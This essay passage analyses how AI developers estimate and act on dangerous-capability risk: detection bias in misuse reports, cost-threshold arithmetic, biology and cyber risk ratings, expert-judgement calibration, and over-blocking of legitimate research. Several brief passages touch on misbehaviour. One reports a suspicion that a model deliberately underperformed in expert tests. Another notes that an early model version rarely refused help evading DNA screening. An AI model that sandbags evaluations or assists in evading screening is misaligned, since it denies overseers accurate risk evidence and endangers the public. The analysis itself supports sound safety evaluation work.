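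Even the labels are uncertain. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, but Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anywhere from none to all of the five could be weapons projects, depending on whose reading is right.

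The five cases are also not a random sample of misuse, because Anthropic could report only what it had detected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. All five cases involved people who had evaded restrictions on the countries where Claude is available, so they can't be used to estimate how often users in permitted countries do similar work. Anthropic also warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so they are not typical.

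Misuse that is easy to detect can appear more common than misuse that is hard to detect, even when it is rarer. Suppose there were 10 obvious attempts at misuse and 100 well-hidden ones, and a developer caught 80 percent of the obvious attempts but only 5 percent of the hidden ones. It would find 8 obvious cases and 5 hidden ones, so most of the known cases would be obvious even though 91 percent of all attempts were hidden. Evaluators who used the known cases to check a classifier would also overestimate how well it works, because the developer had used that classifier to find some of them.

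Collecting more cases in the same way would not remove this bias. Anthropic studied a much larger set of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse, but it also found those through automated safeguards and investigations. The search described in its biology report is a better starting point. It covered 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for both good and harm. Because the search started from a defined body of activity rather than from flagged cases, the concerning cases can be measured as a share of a total, though only for institutions that Anthropic had already linked to its users.

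A developer would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much its safeguards miss. If experts read 1,000 such conversations about biology and found none concerning, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 concerning conversations per million.

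## Deciding and reporting under uncertainty

Evaluators estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, but the developer has to decide whether to release it freely or take precautions such as stronger filters, vetted access or a delay. The developer can err by releasing a dangerous model freely (a missed danger) or by restricting a harmless one (a false alarm).

### When the probability is high enough to act

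If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, precautions have the lower expected cost when:

*p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, precautions are warranted when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Of the models right at this threshold, 20 in every 21 would be harmless. This many false alarms is expected, given how heavily missed dangers are weighted.

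Suppose the model in the 12-case example counts as dangerous if its true success rate on the new task is above 50 percent. The probability that it is dangerous is 4.6 percent with a uniform prior, which is just too low to warrant precautions, but 8.1 percent with the prior learned from the five related tasks, which is high enough. The decision therefore depends on whether the related tasks are comparable to the new one, which cannot be determined from the 12 cases.

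If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss under the uniform prior is 0.92 for free release and 0.95 for precautions. Under the pooled prior, it is 1.63 for free release and 0.92 for precautions. Precautions are therefore the better choice for anyone unsure which of the two priors to use, since they add only 0.03 to the expected loss under the uniform prior but reduce it by 0.71 under the pooled one.

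Other priors are also reasonable. Under a more optimistic prior, equivalent to observing one success and nine failures, the probability is below 0.1 percent, and precautions would almost certainly be a waste. The evaluators should report the probability under each prior and explain why they prefer one.

A single disputed grade matters as much as the prior.

| Answers that experts pass, out of 12 | Uniform prior | Pooled prior |
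|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 3 | 4.6 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 4 | 13.3 percent | 14.8 percent |

Neither prior justifies precautions with 2 passes, but both do with 4. The decision also reverses if tuning inflated the related tasks' average score from 41 to 45 percent, because correcting for this lowers the pooled probability from 8.1 to 4.0 percent. Choosing 50 percent as the worrying success rate has an even larger effect. If the evaluators had chosen 40 percent, the probability would be 17 percent with the uniform prior and about 40 percent with the pooled one.

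Doubts about the proxy alone can rule out free release. Suppose a model below the 50 percent line had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous because the proxy misses something, and a model above the line was at least as likely to be dangerous. The overall probability of danger would then exceed 4.8 percent however badly the model scored, so no test result could justify free release. The evaluators would have to improve the proxy instead of labelling more cases.

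The cost ratio of 20 is a value judgement, and the evaluators can show how it affects the decision. Precautions are justified at any ratio above about 11 under the pooled prior and above about 21 under the uniform prior. A decision-maker who thinks the ratio is 5 or 50 would therefore make the same decision under either prior. The ratio should be set before the results arrive, preferably by people who do not profit from the release.

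### How developers have acted on thin evidence

In 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the launch of ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software, as High for biology and chemistry. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices, which is its standard for High. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, preserves the full wording of a similar statement about GPT-5.

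A developer can also reverse a precautionary rating. OpenAI downgraded GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic responses after release, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. A downgrade can be right if later tests suggest that danger is less likely. But the developer needs to explain it as fully as the original rating, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the company has new evidence or has changed how much risk it will accept.

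For cyberattacks, OpenAI acted on an even earlier signal. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stresses that this August assessment was preliminary, not a classification. Even so, OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical.

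Acting before the final verdict was sensible, since OpenAI could easily have lifted the pause if the later tests had been reassuring. But "cannot rule out" is a very weak statement of evidence. After 12 failures in 12 attempts, evaluators still cannot rule out a success rate of 20 percent. If developers gave even a rough probability, readers could check whether the developers act consistently from one model to the next.

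A Critical rating does not require success on every hard test. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical even though no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests. Those 15 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 18 percent if the challenges are independent, so they do not contradict the rating.

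GPT-6.2 Astra remains at High in biology. OpenAI has nevertheless begun preparing for Critical by developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards, according to passages of the system card that thezvi quotes. He doubts that the model has reached Critical but is not confident that it hasn't.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. In its *System Card* (2026) for them, Anthropic judged in September, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

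The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, gave the same conclusion in November, based partly on an exercise with expert teams. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

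These results are consistent with a model that saves experts a lot of time but does not replace them. The time savings are the weakest of the results, because they are the graders' guesses about work that nobody did. thezvi agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic does not say what score would have triggered CB-2. Without a stated threshold, a model could become dangerous through a series of modest improvements, with no single result that forced a decision.

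Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, includes an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer that changes a threshold between two models should judge the newer model by both versions, so that readers can tell whether a different verdict is due to the model or the new threshold.

Tests tend to detect a crossed threshold late, which is another reason to act early. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the most severe danger that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. This estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have detected a crossing is:

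*1 − e^(−r × d)*

Here *d* is how far the model is past the threshold and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose each generation of models adds one unit of danger and *r* is 1. The tests would have a 39 percent chance of revealing the crossing half a generation after it happened, 63 percent after one generation, and 95 percent after three. The formula assumes that dangers lie on a single scale and that tests never raise false alarms, so it can illustrate the delay but not predict it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate of models' abilities and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go undetected.

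### What two experts can establish

The exercise in which two pandemic scientists judged GPT-6.2 Astra weak at devising novel threats provides much less evidence. According to the passages Turner quotes, the exercise was a pilot in a secure environment, and OpenAI kept the detailed findings within the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

The exercise could have revealed a danger much more easily than it could rule one out. If either expert had drawn out a credible new threat, that would have been strong evidence, even though nobody could safely run the experiment to confirm it. Two failures are much weaker evidence, because if the two were a random sample of the experts who might try, as many as 78 percent of those experts could still succeed, by the same calculation as for the 12 failures.

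The strength of the evidence from the experts' failures also depends on how they worked. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance beforehand that the model could produce dangerous new ideas, and that each expert had an even chance of finding one if it could. If the experts worked independently, their failures lower the probability to 2.7 percent. If they worked as a team, their work counts as one trial, and the probability falls only to 5.3 percent. With a cost ratio of 20, precautions would be warranted only if they worked as a team. A developer can safely publish whether its experts worked separately, how many hours they spent and how they reached their verdict, since none of this reveals a threat.

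Adding experts would not help if the model was deliberately underperforming, as thezvi suspects. They would then probably all fail for the same reason.

### Structured expert judgement and its calibration problem

Structured expert judgement is a family of procedures for turning experts' opinions into probabilities that others can examine. Analysts write a precise question, and each expert answers it privately with an estimate and a range. The experts then usually read one another's reasons and revise their answers, again in private, so that a senior or confident colleague has less influence. Finally, the analysts combine the answers using a rule they chose beforehand.

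The rule used to combine expert estimates can determine the decision. Suppose one expert puts the probability of danger at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, and missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions. The ordinary average is 5.5 percent, which is high enough to justify precautions. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2 percent, which is too low. Analysts should therefore publish the individual estimates as well as the combined one.

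Experts can also be systematically overconfident. An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts also ask experts "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts already know, and give more weight to the experts who do better on them. Suppose an expert gives a range they are 90 percent sure of for each of ten seed questions, but only five ranges contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 0.2 percent of the time, so even ten questions can expose severe overconfidence.

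Small probabilities are much harder to check, and the decision rule depends on them. Suppose an expert gives certain events a 5 percent chance, but they happen 10 percent of the time. Analysts would need about 150 such predictions with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, and nobody has close to that many for novel threats.

Analysts could take seed questions from harmless biology, such as unpublished experiments, but an expert who predicts ordinary experiments well may still misjudge a new kind of weapon. Experts have also misjudged AI models in both directions. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI models in the laboratory trial, while AISI underestimated the models when it expected its Zero Energy network to defeat every one released in 2026. Analysts therefore cannot correct such forecasts by shifting them all the same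 way.

Structured judgement is still better than an informal discussion, because it leaves a record that evaluators can check against later events. In the twelve-case example, they could use it to estimate how closely the related tasks resemble the new one. They should treat that estimate as another assumption to vary, because it would not be a measurement even if the experts agreed on it.

### Missed danger against blocked research

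The main argument for precaution is that proof is hard to get in time. In a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, Steph Guerra of RAND said that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean testing whether someone can build a weapon. If developers waited for that kind of proof, it might come from an attack. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, warned in the same article that a single disaster would destroy public trust in science and medicine for years. If he is right, researchers also have a lot to lose from a missed danger.

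The argument against restrictions is that they often block valuable work. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind pointed out that the information used to create a biological weapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine. Relman, who favours prudence, accepts that scientists disagree about how large the risk from AI is. If restrictions delay a vaccine, a false alarm also leads to deaths, and a cost ratio of 20 may be too high.

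Developers' figures suggest that false alarms are common. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 card that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and concedes that this creates friction for harmless users. OpenAI also acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology.

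Better safeguards can ease the conflict. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the extra blocks in Fable 5.1 added no protection.

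If better targeting made a false alarm 40 percent less harmful, a missed danger would be 33 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, and the threshold for acting would fall from 4.8 to 2.9 percent. Precautions in the twelve-case example would then be warranted even with the uniform prior. If targeting stayed the same but the precautions prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise from 4.8 to 9.1 percent, and they would not be warranted under either prior. Developers therefore have good reason to act on weak evidence when a safeguard is effective and a false alarm would do little harm, but much less reason when the safeguard is poorly targeted and easy to evade.

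Withholding a model is the most expensive precaution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If withholding a harmless model costs five times as much as adding filters to it, the cost ratio falls from 20 to 4 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. A developer could reasonably release the model in the example with filters.

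Vetted access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer, reduces the burden on legitimate researchers. But vetting has to check more than whether an applicant is a scientist, because the people in Anthropic's five published cases of possible biological misuse were scientists.

### What a report should state

Readers can apply their own cost ratio and priors only if evaluators publish the details behind a verdict. SecureBio's account of its GPT-6.2 Astra tests is a good example. It gives the dates when SecureBio received access and delivered its findings, identifies the safeguards active in each version, and explains that its knowledge scores exclude refused answers. The full report also compares the assessment with AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent evaluations.

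The dates matter because the model changed during the tests. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported four days later that one early version rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. A report that gave one refusal rate without identifying the version could have been badly misleading.

For the twelve-case example, a report would need to include at least the following.

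| Item | Twelve-case example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | With a technician's tools, the model can solve at least half of all problems of this kind |
| Cases | 12, of which the model solved 3; any that share a source |
| Runs | One per case |
| Source of labels | Experts, with their separate verdicts and any disagreements |
| Elicitation | Set-up tuned on related tasks and fixed before the model saw the 12 cases; tools and computing time allowed |
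| Interval | 5.5 to 57.2 percent (exact, 95 percent) |
| Pooling assumptions | Probability of a rate above 50 percent: 4.6 percent with a uniform prior, 8.1 percent pooled, 4.0 percent pooled and corrected for tuning |
| What would change the verdict | A different cost ratio or danger line, one changed grade, or the results of two more cases |

The last row shows where further work would be most useful. Suppose the evaluators commit to labelling exactly two more cases. If the model fails both, the probability of danger falls to 1.8 percent with the uniform prior and 4.5 percent with the uncorrected pooled one, which is too low to justify precautions at a cost ratio of 20. If it solves at least one, the probabilities are at least 5.9 and 8.8 percent, which is high enough. With two more expert verdicts, these two priors would therefore lead to the same decision, and the developer could keep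 temporary precautions in place until the verdicts arrived.
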